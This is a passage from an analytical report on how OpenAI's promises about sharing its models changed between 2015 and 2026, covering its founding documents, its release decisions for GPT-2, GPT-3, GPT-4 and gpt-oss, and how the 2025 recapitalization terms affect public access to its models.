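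For most small organisations, the price and convenience of hosted models probably outweigh the risk of losing one, provided they prepare for it. The June order affected only two models, so a customer who had already tested Opus 4.8 could have switched to it almost immediately. A rule about country or ownership removes all of a maker's models at once, so the fallback has to come from another company or from weights the customer has saved.

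## What OpenAI promised to share and what it released, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI now sells access to hosted models on terms that leave most of the risk with the customer. Its founders set it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory that would share its work. They described this plan differently to the public, the state of Delaware and the US tax authority, and some of those statements had far more legal weight than others.

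### The founding documents

| Document | What OpenAI wrote about sharing | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation, 8 December 2015 | It would "seek to open source technology" when applicable | Part of the nonprofit's legal purpose, though the directors could amend it |
| Launch announcement, 11 December 2015 | It would encourage researchers to publish, and share any patents | A public statement |
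| Application for tax exemption, 2016 | It would share software under open-source licences and keep ownership | A statement of plans to the tax authority |
| Charter, April 2018 | It expected to publish less in future | A policy, which later agreements refer to |

The certificate of incorporation matters most, because a nonprofit may use its property only for the purpose written there. A copy accompanies OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed to join California's register of charities. The certificate states that the nonprofit's purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Another article irrevocably dedicates all the nonprofit's property to this purpose.

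The dedication is strong, but the sentence about open source is weak. OpenAI only had to "seek" to open source its technology "when applicable", a phrase the certificate does not define. The certificate also does not specify which parts of a system OpenAI should publish, how soon, or under what licence. A board that kept a model private because it thought the model too dangerous to publish could still have claimed to be following the clause, though that claim would have been harder to defend if the board had kept everything secret purely to make money.

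The directors could also rewrite the clause. Under the bylaws they were the nonprofit's only members, so they elected their own successors and voted on any amendment to the certificate. In April 2020 OpenAI changed its purpose to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The new text, which *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) quotes, keeps "when applicable" but replaces the words about open source with a commitment to "seek to distribute" the technology. A company can reasonably describe selling access through an API as distributing its technology, but would struggle to describe it as open sourcing.

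A coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned California's attorney general to act against OpenAI. They called the amendment an illegal diversion of charitable assets, arguing that money donated under the old purpose, and anything OpenAI built with it, had to be used for that purpose. They accepted that there are reasons to worry about open source AI, but thought OpenAI had made the change to maximise profits. OpenAI (2025) told the attorney general's office in May that the whole enterprise would remain committed to developing safe AGI for the benefit of humanity.

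The coalition's legal point is serious, but winning it would not have made many more models open. The original clause also said "when applicable", so the board could have withheld GPT-3 under that wording too. Users could not have enforced either version. Only the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have done so. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from critics of the restructuring, describes them as OpenAI's primary regulators.

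The launch announcement is better known than the certificate but promises less. OpenAI (2015) wrote that it would strongly encourage researchers to publish "papers, blog posts, or code" and would share any patents with the world. Only the patent promise is a firm commitment, because a laboratory can encourage publication and still stop a particular paper. The announcement does not mention trained models.

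OpenAI made its most definite promise to share its work in its application to the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. According to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI wrote that it would regularly release its results and share its software "under open source software licenses". It also wrote that it had no plans to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations.

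In the same application, OpenAI said it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. Ownership is consistent with open-source licensing, but it also allowed OpenAI to publish GPT-2 and then license GPT-3 to Microsoft.

Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that an organisation must report any change of plans in its annual tax returns, and that OpenAI had done so. The application therefore didn't commit OpenAI to sharing its software permanently, because OpenAI could change its 2016 plans if it disclosed the change.

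In its Charter of April 2018, a statement of the principles it would follow, OpenAI said that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". It would instead share more research on safety, policy and standards. Elon Musk, who had left the board that February, had answered "Sounds fine" when Altman sent him a draft containing this passage.

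The Charter has gained legal weight since then. Investors who signed OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) accepted that the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles came before any obligation to make a profit. In an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) over the recapitalization, the company agreed to publish the Charter. Neither step does much to help users obtain a model, because OpenAI mostly uses the Charter's passage on sharing research to warn that it expects to share less.

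### What the founders meant by "open"

The founders had discussed limits on openness before OpenAI existed. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that Altman proposed an "ongoing conversation" in June 2015 about which work to open-source and which to keep back. Musk agreed. In November Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The bylaws that took effect on 4 January 2016 contain nothing about releasing technology.

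On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk forwarded his co-founders a warning that open-sourcing AI could make the world less safe. The sender, whose name is redacted in the court documents, had also sent him a blog essay on the subject. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", a sudden and very rapid improvement in AI. He argued that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easier for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind.

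Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once somebody had built it, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

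The archive contains no reply from Altman or from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's technology chief, but Brockman expressed much the same view in March. A fact-checker for *Wired* had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply saying that this seemed best in the short term, that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, and that OpenAI would always give away "all the benefits". Musk approved this reply too.

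When Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email as evidence that Musk knew the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. The email is strong evidence about Musk but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI had told everyone else, because outsiders had seen the announcement but not the email. Openness could help with recruitment only if researchers believed in it. Sutskever was also writing about AI close to human level, so his argument does not obviously cover a text generator from 2020.

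A more practical problem for users is that they could hardly ever show that OpenAI had failed to meet his definition. Anyone can check whether software is open in the sense that it comes with its source code. But if "open" means that everyone benefits, a free chatbot, a cheaper API or a new medicine would all count, and OpenAI decides which to provide.

### The mission line in the tax returns

A US nonprofit describes its mission in its annual tax return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's wording for 2016 to 2024 and marks each change.

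| Tax year | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | OpenAI wants to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" |
| 2018 | The sentence about sharing has gone |
| 2020 | AI should benefit "humanity", no longer "humanity as a whole" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will develop and deploy safe AI itself, where it had wanted to help the world build it |
| 2022 | OpenAI adds that its AI should benefit humanity "safely" |
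| 2024 | One sentence remains: to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |

The 2024 version no longer describes OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI also removed the aim of distributing AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible, which had been in every earlier version and was the closest the line came to a commitment on access.

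Willison notes that the line has some legal weight because the tax authority can use it to judge whether an organisation still deserves its exemption. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". She also quotes Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor who studies nonprofit accountability, who argues that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when the mission does not mention it. His argument also applies to sharing, which OpenAI removed from the line six years before it removed safety.

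The last change partly brought the 2024 tax return into line with OpenAI's 2018 Charter and 2020 certificate, which had used almost the same sentence. The timing is still awkward, because Altman signed the return on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the recapitalization.

In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, OpenAI cited its free offering of the o1-mini model as an example of making AI's benefits widely available. Free use of a hosted model is a real benefit, but by the time Altman signed the return, OpenAI had replaced o1-mini in ChatGPT and ended access to it through the API.

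### GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

| Date | Structure and money | Release |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | The founders discuss a for-profit company | |
| 14 February 2019 | | GPT-2 announced, with only a small version published |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces its for-profit arm | |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | |
| November 2019 | | Full GPT-2 weights |
| April 2020 | "Open source" leaves the purpose clause | |
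| June 2020 | | GPT-3, through an API |
| September 2020 | Microsoft licenses GPT-3 | |
| March 2023 | | GPT-4, hosted, without technical details |
| 5 August 2025 | | gpt-oss weights under Apache 2.0 |
| 28 October 2025 | Recapitalization | |
| 29 October 2025 | | gpt-oss-safeguard weights under Apache 2.0 |

GPT-2 was a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so at first it published only a paper and a version less than a tenth of the size. Many researchers thought it was exaggerating the danger. OpenAI then published larger versions in stages, watched for misuse, and released the full weights in November 2019 after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

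Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the fear of releasing GPT-2's weights "misplaced", but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing increasingly capable systems so that society can adapt to each one. OpenAI had used this method for GPT-2 by publishing larger and larger weight files. From GPT-3 onwards, it applied the method to hosted models, which it could change or withdraw.

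In May 2020, OpenAI published a detailed paper on the design and training data of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. It did not release the weights, but opened an API to selected developers the following month. It gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, few organisations could run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off people who misused the API.

GPT-3's size was a fair reason to offer an API. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up 350 gigabytes and need at least 11 of the 32-gigabyte accelerators common at the time. A small company that couldn't load the weights could do more with the API. But size doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld the weights from universities and cloud companies that could have run the model and hosted it for others. In September 2020, Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the underlying model, while everyone else continued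 to use the API.

The GPT-3 paper still gave outsiders who wanted to build similar models a public description to work from. The volunteers who founded EleutherAI came together in 2020 to build an open model like GPT-3, and BigScience published BLOOM, which is about the same size, in 2022.

OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. The technical report of March 2023 gave test results and discussed risks, but left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and safety as its reasons. Sutskever told *The Verge* that the company's earlier openness had been wrong.

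OpenAI kept publishing the weights of some models. It released CLIP, which matches images with text, in 2021, and the speech recogniser Whisper in 2022, both under the MIT licence. A hospital can run Whisper on its own computers to transcribe doctors' dictation. OpenAI kept its most capable language models for its own service and released specialised tools that competed less with that service.

### Did the for-profit arm close the models?

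OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model 25 days before it announced its for-profit arm, and released it almost eight months after the announcement. This order does not fit the account that OpenAI took investors' money and then stopped sharing. It suggests that the for-profit arm was not the only reason for secrecy.

However, the founders had been planning to raise money long before they announced the new arm. OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that AGI would need vast computing power. That July, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI had to grow from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors as soon as possible. Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit structure "may not be the right one now". Within days, Brockman had outlined a plan to add a for-profit company in 2018. OpenAI itself has published some of the emails from this period.

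When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, its leaders had known for more than 18 months that they would probably need investors. They could have worried about spam and also known that the model would be worth more if nobody else had it. The order in which OpenAI announced the two decisions doesn't show which motive led it to withhold the model, or whether both did.

Sutskever's email is better evidence because it predates the fundraising plans by more than a year. He already wanted OpenAI to become less open when it had $1 billion in pledged donations and no investors to satisfy, so money cannot be the whole explanation. It probably helps explain why OpenAI stopped sharing so early, when its models were nowhere near the AGI Sutskever had in mind. OpenAI gave revenue as a reason for the GPT-3 API and competition as a reason for withholding details of GPT-4.

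The nonprofit legally controlled OpenAI throughout these years, while OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2, withheld those of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and released weights again in 2025. The board's members changed, but nonprofit control evidently allowed either choice. Competition seems to better explain why OpenAI returned to open weights. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but that not everyone at the company agreed.

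Nobody can say what a purely nonprofit OpenAI would have released. It might have published every model, or it might have run out of money before it could train GPT-3. OpenAI had raised only about $135 million in donations by the end of 2023, according to totals it gave in March 2024. That was far less than Microsoft's first investment.

### What OpenAI released in gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI reported that the larger one came close to o4-mini, one of its smaller hosted reasoning models, on standard tests. Two days later it launched GPT-5, which was much better and available only as a hosted model.

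Besides the usual permissions, the Apache 2.0 licence lets users use any OpenAI patents that the models would otherwise infringe. A user who sues someone, claiming that the models infringe a patent, loses that patent licence. OpenAI added a short usage policy that asks users to obey the law.

OpenAI released the weights, the tokenizer, code for running the models and a description of their architecture. Users can also read the models' full reasoning, which OpenAI hides in its hosted products. OpenAI withheld the training data, the training code and the base model (the version before a developer trains it to answer questions). The release therefore does not meet the Open Source AI Definition.

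It probably passes the EU's test. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At the chip's full speed for 16-bit arithmetic, about 10¹⁵ operations a second, that would be roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Real training runs are much less efficient, so the total should be below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

A medium-sized organisation can afford the hardware to run these models. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, but OpenAI stores most of them at a little over 4 bits each, so the file is about 65 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte accelerator. The smaller model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

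Renting one accelerator for two hours a night to process the hospital's 50,000 discharge letters would cost about $2,200 a year, compared with $44,000 for Kimi K3. Using GPT-5.6 Sol through the API would cost about the same as renting the accelerator, and the hospital would get a newer and stronger model.

Before the release, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the larger model could become if someone modified it to do harm. Its researchers removed the model's refusals and trained it to perform as well as possible on risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity, a process they called malicious fine-tuning.

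The altered model still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. It did slightly better than other developers' open-weight models on some biology tests, but it did not substantially advance what people could already download. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

This is a much better test than most open-weight models get, and OpenAI ran it while it could still cancel the release. Its weakness is that it compares the model with other open models. If each developer may publish a model slightly more dangerous than those already available, the danger can grow a great deal without anyone failing the test. The result also depends on the training methods of 2025, and copies of the model will still exist when better methods arrive.

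In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two versions of its gpt-oss models that sort content according to rules the user writes. A forum could use one to flag posts that break its policies. OpenAI's best models were still not available to download.

### The name "OpenAI" as a trademark

The law treats OpenAI's name as a trademark, which identifies the seller of a product. The company's own dispute over the name shows that trademark protection has little to do with openness. Even so, people often criticise OpenAI as though its name were a promise it had broken.

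Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur, owned the web domain open.ai and applied to register "Open AI" as a trademark on the day OpenAI launched. The US trademark office put his version on a secondary register for names that describe a product without yet identifying one seller. OpenAI sued Ravine's company in 2023, after the company began offering an image generator on the site. In February 2024 a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ordered the company to stop using the name while the case continued. An appeals court upheld the order that year, and Gonzalez Rogers ruled for OpenAI in 2025.

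To protect a descriptive name as a trademark, its owner has to show that the public has come to connect it with one seller. The Open Source Initiative never met this requirement for "open source", but OpenAI could meet it with its millions of users and years of press coverage. OpenAI did not have to show that its models were open or that it had published any weights.

The trademark office can refuse a name that falsely describes a product if buyers are likely to believe the description. This rule might have blocked the name OpenAI for a new company that sold only closed models. It is unlikely to do so now, because most people who see the name think of ChatGPT, and few expect to download the model behind it.

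The Apache 2.0 licence for gpt-oss gives no general permission to use OpenAI's trademarks, so a company may sell a modified version but may not present it as an OpenAI product.

### Broad distribution as the goal in 2026

In OpenAI's *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman wrote that either a few companies would control superintelligence or people would hold power in a decentralised way. He preferred the second, and wanted to put "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible. OpenAI (2026) repeated the principle of resisting concentrated power in its policy agenda of 3 June.

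Altman made the argument again a few days later, when OpenAI announced that it had filed to sell shares to the public. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that he published a long post arguing for broad distribution of AI rather than control by a handful of companies or governments.

This is close to what Sutskever wrote in 2016, and OpenAI can reasonably claim to have acted on it, since far more people can use ChatGPT than can run gpt-oss-120b. But in April Altman described this as something people will do "with our services", which leaves most of the control with OpenAI. Meta's similar language has the same implication for Meta.

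He also acknowledged that the principles could change. He could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give users less power in exchange for more "resilience" against AI's dangers, and he promised to be open about when and why. One such period began within weeks of the June post, when OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6, though people who had downloaded gpt-oss could still use it.

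## How OpenAI moved from nonprofit to public benefit corporation, and what the terms say about access

The nonprofit that made OpenAI's founding promises no longer runs the business, but it still controls OpenAI by appointing the directors of the operating company. OpenAI adopted this structure ten years after its founding, having abandoned an earlier plan.

| Period | Structure | Who runs the business | What investors can earn |
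|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | There are no investors |
| 2019–October 2025 | Capped-profit company under the nonprofit | The nonprofit, through a manager company it owns | Profits up to a cap |
| Plan of December 2024, dropped in May 2025 | Public benefit corporation beside a separate charity | The corporation's own board | No cap |
| Since 28 October 2025 | Public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, under the OpenAI Foundation | A board that the Foundation appoints | No cap |

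### The nonprofit and the capped-profit company

A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so OpenAI at first depended on donations. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) explains that the founders expected donations to be enough, but that donations could not cover the cost of computing power. GPT-3 needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, which OpenAI had released two years earlier.

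In 2019 OpenAI's board created a company that could take investment but limited what investors could earn. The nonprofit transferred some of its assets to the company in return for a stake, at a price based on an independent valuation. Any profit above the investors' limits would also go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, a figure that also appears in TBPN Digest's *OpenAI abandons for-profit conversion, will remain under nonprofit control* (2025). Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would have earned $3 billion without the cap, the nonprofit would have received the other $2 billion. If the stake had earned $400 million, the investor would have kept all of it, so the cap mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable.

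The profit cap gave nobody a right to use a model. The terms on AGI came closer, because OpenAI reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The nonprofit could in theory have kept AGI off the market or given it away.

### What happened when the board used its power

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and removed Brockman as a director. Nearly all OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

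The board had acted within its legal powers. But OpenAI could not operate without its staff or Microsoft's computers, and the board could not force employees to stay or Microsoft to keep providing the computers. The coalition that petitioned California's attorney general thought employees supported Altman to protect the value of their shares. OpenAI called this an "outrageous claim" and said there was no reason to doubt that their support was sincere. Both motives are plausible, since employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion and many had worked with Altman for years.

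*Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, from the American consumer group Public Citizen, argues that OpenAI has functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least that month. This overstates the legal position, because nonprofit control later gave two attorneys general the power to change OpenAI's plans. But it fits what happened as a description of who was likely to win a dispute inside OpenAI.

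A board that wanted to publish the weights of OpenAI's best model could face a similar revolt. The board would need far fewer people to upload the weights than to run the company, and nobody could reverse the release. But employees and investors would have strong financial reasons to object, and they would only have to delay the release until the directors gave way or left.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

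By 2024 OpenAI wanted to offer investors ordinary shares. It told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its structure, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that the structure change.

Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own some of the corporation's shares and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general supervise the nonprofit because it is a charity, so they would also have lost nearly all their influence over OpenAI's models.

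OpenAI's board reversed this part of the plan on 5 May 2025. OpenAI (2025) said it had listened to civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The company still planned to remove the profit caps. Altman told employees that a cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies".

In the same letter, Altman wrote, "We want to open source very capable models." OpenAI released gpt-oss three months later, so he meant it at least in part. But he was expressing a wish, and neither attorney general later made open-sourcing models a condition of the restructuring.

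Not For Private Gain (2025) replied that keeping "control" might mean little, because the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance its mission against shareholders' profits. Directors chosen by the nonprofit have the same duty as those chosen by investors, so if the nonprofit dismissed directors for favouring profit, their successors might favour it too. The group also noted that there was no reported case of shareholders enforcing a Delaware public benefit corporation's mission. These were good objections, and the attorneys general dealt with some of them.

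### The recapitalization and Microsoft's rights

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. This implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

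The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Whether the Foundation made a good bargain depends on how well OpenAI does. Reuters reported in 2023 that the nonprofit owned about 2% of the old company. At a value of $500 billion, with no investor near a cap, that stake would have been worth $10 billion. The new stake is worth 13 times as much. But if OpenAI earned many trillions, the old caps would have sent much of the money to the nonprofit, and that money would now go to shareholders. Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside OpenAI can fully compare the two arrangements, because the company has not published the details of the caps or the warrant.

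Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has built AGI, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its exclusive claim on OpenAI's cloud business, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now cover AGI, so the nonprofit lost its clearest claim to decide what happens to AGI.

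Microsoft and OpenAI also announced that OpenAI could now release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, which they did not publish. The announcement suggests that their earlier contract had limited such releases. A future OpenAI board that wanted to publish a model's weights might therefore need to check the company's contract with Microsoft first.

### California's memorandum, clause by clause

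The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out the conditions on which Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to OpenAI's change of structure. The clauses below matter most for access.

| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | While the Foundation holds Class N stock, it alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them | The Foundation chooses the people who set release policy |
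| 3 | OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation | AGI should benefit humanity, by whatever means the directors choose |
| 4 | OpenAI Group publishes the Charter | The public can read OpenAI's principles |
| 8 | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | Ordinary decisions about prices and licences fall outside the rule |
| 11 | The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model | The committee can prevent access but cannot order it |
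| 13 | OpenAI Group gives the Foundation the models, research and staff it reasonably needs, free of charge | One organisation gets guaranteed access |
| 17 | OpenAI Group reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | Reports could cover access, but the clause does not require it |
| 19 | The Foundation gives the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to certain major changes | The attorney general gets a warning, but users do not |

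Class N stock is separate from the Foundation's 26% stake, so the Foundation can sell ordinary shares without losing its power to appoint directors. Under clause 7, OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, issue other shares with votes in director elections. The Foundation's board can give up the Class N stock.

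The other shareholders have one check on the Foundation's choices. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors, though the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the motion would need about 90% of the remaining votes to pass. Microsoft could block it by siding with the Foundation. Removal becomes easier as the Foundation's percentage falls, so selling shares would slightly weaken its control.

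Clause 8 is the main limit on directors' freedom to weigh the mission against shareholders' interests. It bars them from considering profits when they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. But OpenAI would probably treat the retirement of GPT-4o, the price of GPT-5.6 or a choice between an API and an Apache licence as mainly commercial, and directors may consider shareholders' interests in those decisions.

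The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not sit on OpenAI Group's board. The memorandum's strongest power over releases is in clause 11, which lets the committee demand changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee could have stopped the release of gpt-oss, but the clause does not let it require OpenAI to publish a model such as GPT-5.

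Clause 13 is the only clause that entitles anyone to a model. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could perhaps use this clause to run a free service for small clinics, but it probably could not publish the weights it received, because any arrangement for sharing research and intellectual property must preserve their value.

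Clause 19 requires notice of a change of control, changes to OpenAI Group's mission or to the Class N rights, and a move out of California. The clause gives the attorney general no veto, but he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense during the 21 days and then go to court if he thinks the change is unlawful. It does not require notice of a decision to stop publishing weights or to close the API.

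Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the memorandum, and a court in San Francisco settles their disputes. A hospital that lost access to a model would have no claim under the memorandum.

### How Delaware's terms compare

OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, so it also needed Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, not to object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same commitments as California's, including the Foundation's power over appointments, the shared mission, the safety committee and the Foundation's access to models.

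California requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter, while Delaware describes the company as using its principles to carry out the mission. California also wanted both headquarters to stay in the state. Delaware requires at least two Foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, to be off OpenAI Group's board within a year. California's clause names the chair and "at least one current NFP director", which could mean that someone already on the Foundation's board in 2025 had to give up a seat on OpenAI Group's board.

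Jennings's office says its legal role is to represent the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". A patient in Munich is therefore a beneficiary of the Foundation, but has to rely on Jennings, an official in Delaware, to act on their behalf.

Neither office made public access a separate condition. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had secured concessions on the use of charitable assets, safety and keeping OpenAI in California. Jennings said she hoped the technology would bring "unprecedented access to information for underserved communities".

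### The memorandum and the five access questions

| Question | The OpenAI Foundation | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| May I use it? | Yes, where its mission reasonably requires it | On whatever terms OpenAI sets |
| Can I obtain it? | Yes, from OpenAI Group | Only if OpenAI offers it |
| Can I run it? | OpenAI Group must supply reasonable services free | The memorandum provides no service or hardware |
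| Can I study and change it? | It can get research and technology, with their value protected | No right to weights, data or code |
| Can it be taken away? | Not without its written consent to ending the agreement | Yes |

The memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish weights, license a model openly or keep a service running. OpenAI could comply with every clause while keeping all its future models on its own servers. It could also comply while withdrawing a model without notice, and a hospital that relied on that model would have only its contract to protect it.

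This is partly because the attorneys general had to decide whether a charity was getting fair value for its assets and keeping to its purpose, which no longer mentioned open source. They were also more worried about OpenAI releasing dangerous models than about it releasing too few. A duty to publish weights would have conflicted with the safety committee's work unless the duty had many exceptions.

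They could still have asked for more without requiring open weights. For example, they could have asked OpenAI to promise to preserve retired models, as Anthropic has, or to give a minimum notice period before closing a service. Either promise could have included an exception allowing the safety committee to withdraw a dangerous model.

### How the Foundation could choose openness

The Foundation could still use its power over appointments to make OpenAI's models more open. If its board decided that publishing weights serves the mission, it could appoint directors to OpenAI Group who agree and remove those who don't. The new directors could then order management to release a model under an open licence.

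OpenAI's directors would have to consider shareholders' interests, but Delaware law gives them wide freedom in how they balance those interests against others. Investors would find it hard to overturn a reasoned decision to publish an older model, or a small one like gpt-oss. Publishing the newest flagship while OpenAI was still selling it would be riskier, because shareholders could argue that the directors had given away the company's main asset with little regard for their interests.

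The larger obstacle is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. At the closing, every Foundation director except the safety committee's chair was also a director of OpenAI Group. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". It makes decisions faster, but a board is unlikely to dismiss its own members for failing to follow its wishes.

The Foundation also has a financial reason to keep models closed. If publishing a flagship model's weights reduced OpenAI's revenue, the Foundation's shares would lose value and it would have less to give away. The warrant gives it a further reason to prefer paid access over free weights, because it pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold. Not For Private Gain raises a separate concern, that the warrant rewards speed when the public might need caution.

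It might be simpler for the Foundation to pay another organisation to develop open models. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), by the chair of both boards, announced that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against AI's risks. The plan includes open-source health datasets but no open models. Developing a leading model is usually estimated to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so $25 billion could pay for dozens. The Foundation could give some of the money to an institute such as Ai2, which already publishes its models' weights, code and data, and OpenAI Group would not have to give up anything.

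### What the critics say, and OpenAI's answers

Not For Private Gain described the outcome as a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Its strongest praise was for the rule on safety decisions and the power to halt releases. It objected that the rule did not cover other conflicts between profit and the mission, such as lobbying, and that the September 2024 document defining the safety committee's powers is unpublished.

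OpenAI answered its critics mainly with an argument about competition. In its letter to Bonta, it argued that without the change of structure, companies with no charitable mission would outspend it, and a few of them could end up controlling AGI. It denied that the nonprofit was converting into a business, and compared the arrangement to Mozilla's, in which a nonprofit owns the company behind the Firefox browser. It also cited free access to ChatGPT, which by then had more than 500 million users, as evidence that it was keeping to its mission.

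The argument about competition is a persuasive reason for raising money, but it does not explain why the new terms had to leave access entirely to the directors. Mozilla is an awkward comparison because it publishes Firefox's source code under an open licence.

A year later, the critics' *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that the Foundation had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. In July 2026 the Foundation appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, only to its own board. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors then sat on both boards. Christiano's appointment met Delaware's condition, but it fits California's wording less well because he had not been a director in 2025.

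The Report Card also criticises a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. D'Angelo's stake matters because OpenAI counts him as independent, and under the memorandum OpenAI Group's own board decides which directors are independent. The Report Card also claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the safety committee properly, but no clause does.

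Outsiders have had little information to judge the Foundation's work by. Taylor gave no timetable for spending the $25 billion. The Foundation's earlier fund for community groups and other nonprofits was worth $50 million, or about 0.04% of its stake at the closing. Most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it will need to sell some, or borrow, to spend on the larger scale it has promised.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) stated that OpenAI's first annual report was due soon. A useful report would list the models OpenAI had released, restricted and retired during the year, and explain how each decision served its mission. OpenAI could also satisfy the clause with a much vaguer report.

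### Investigations and a lawsuit in 2026

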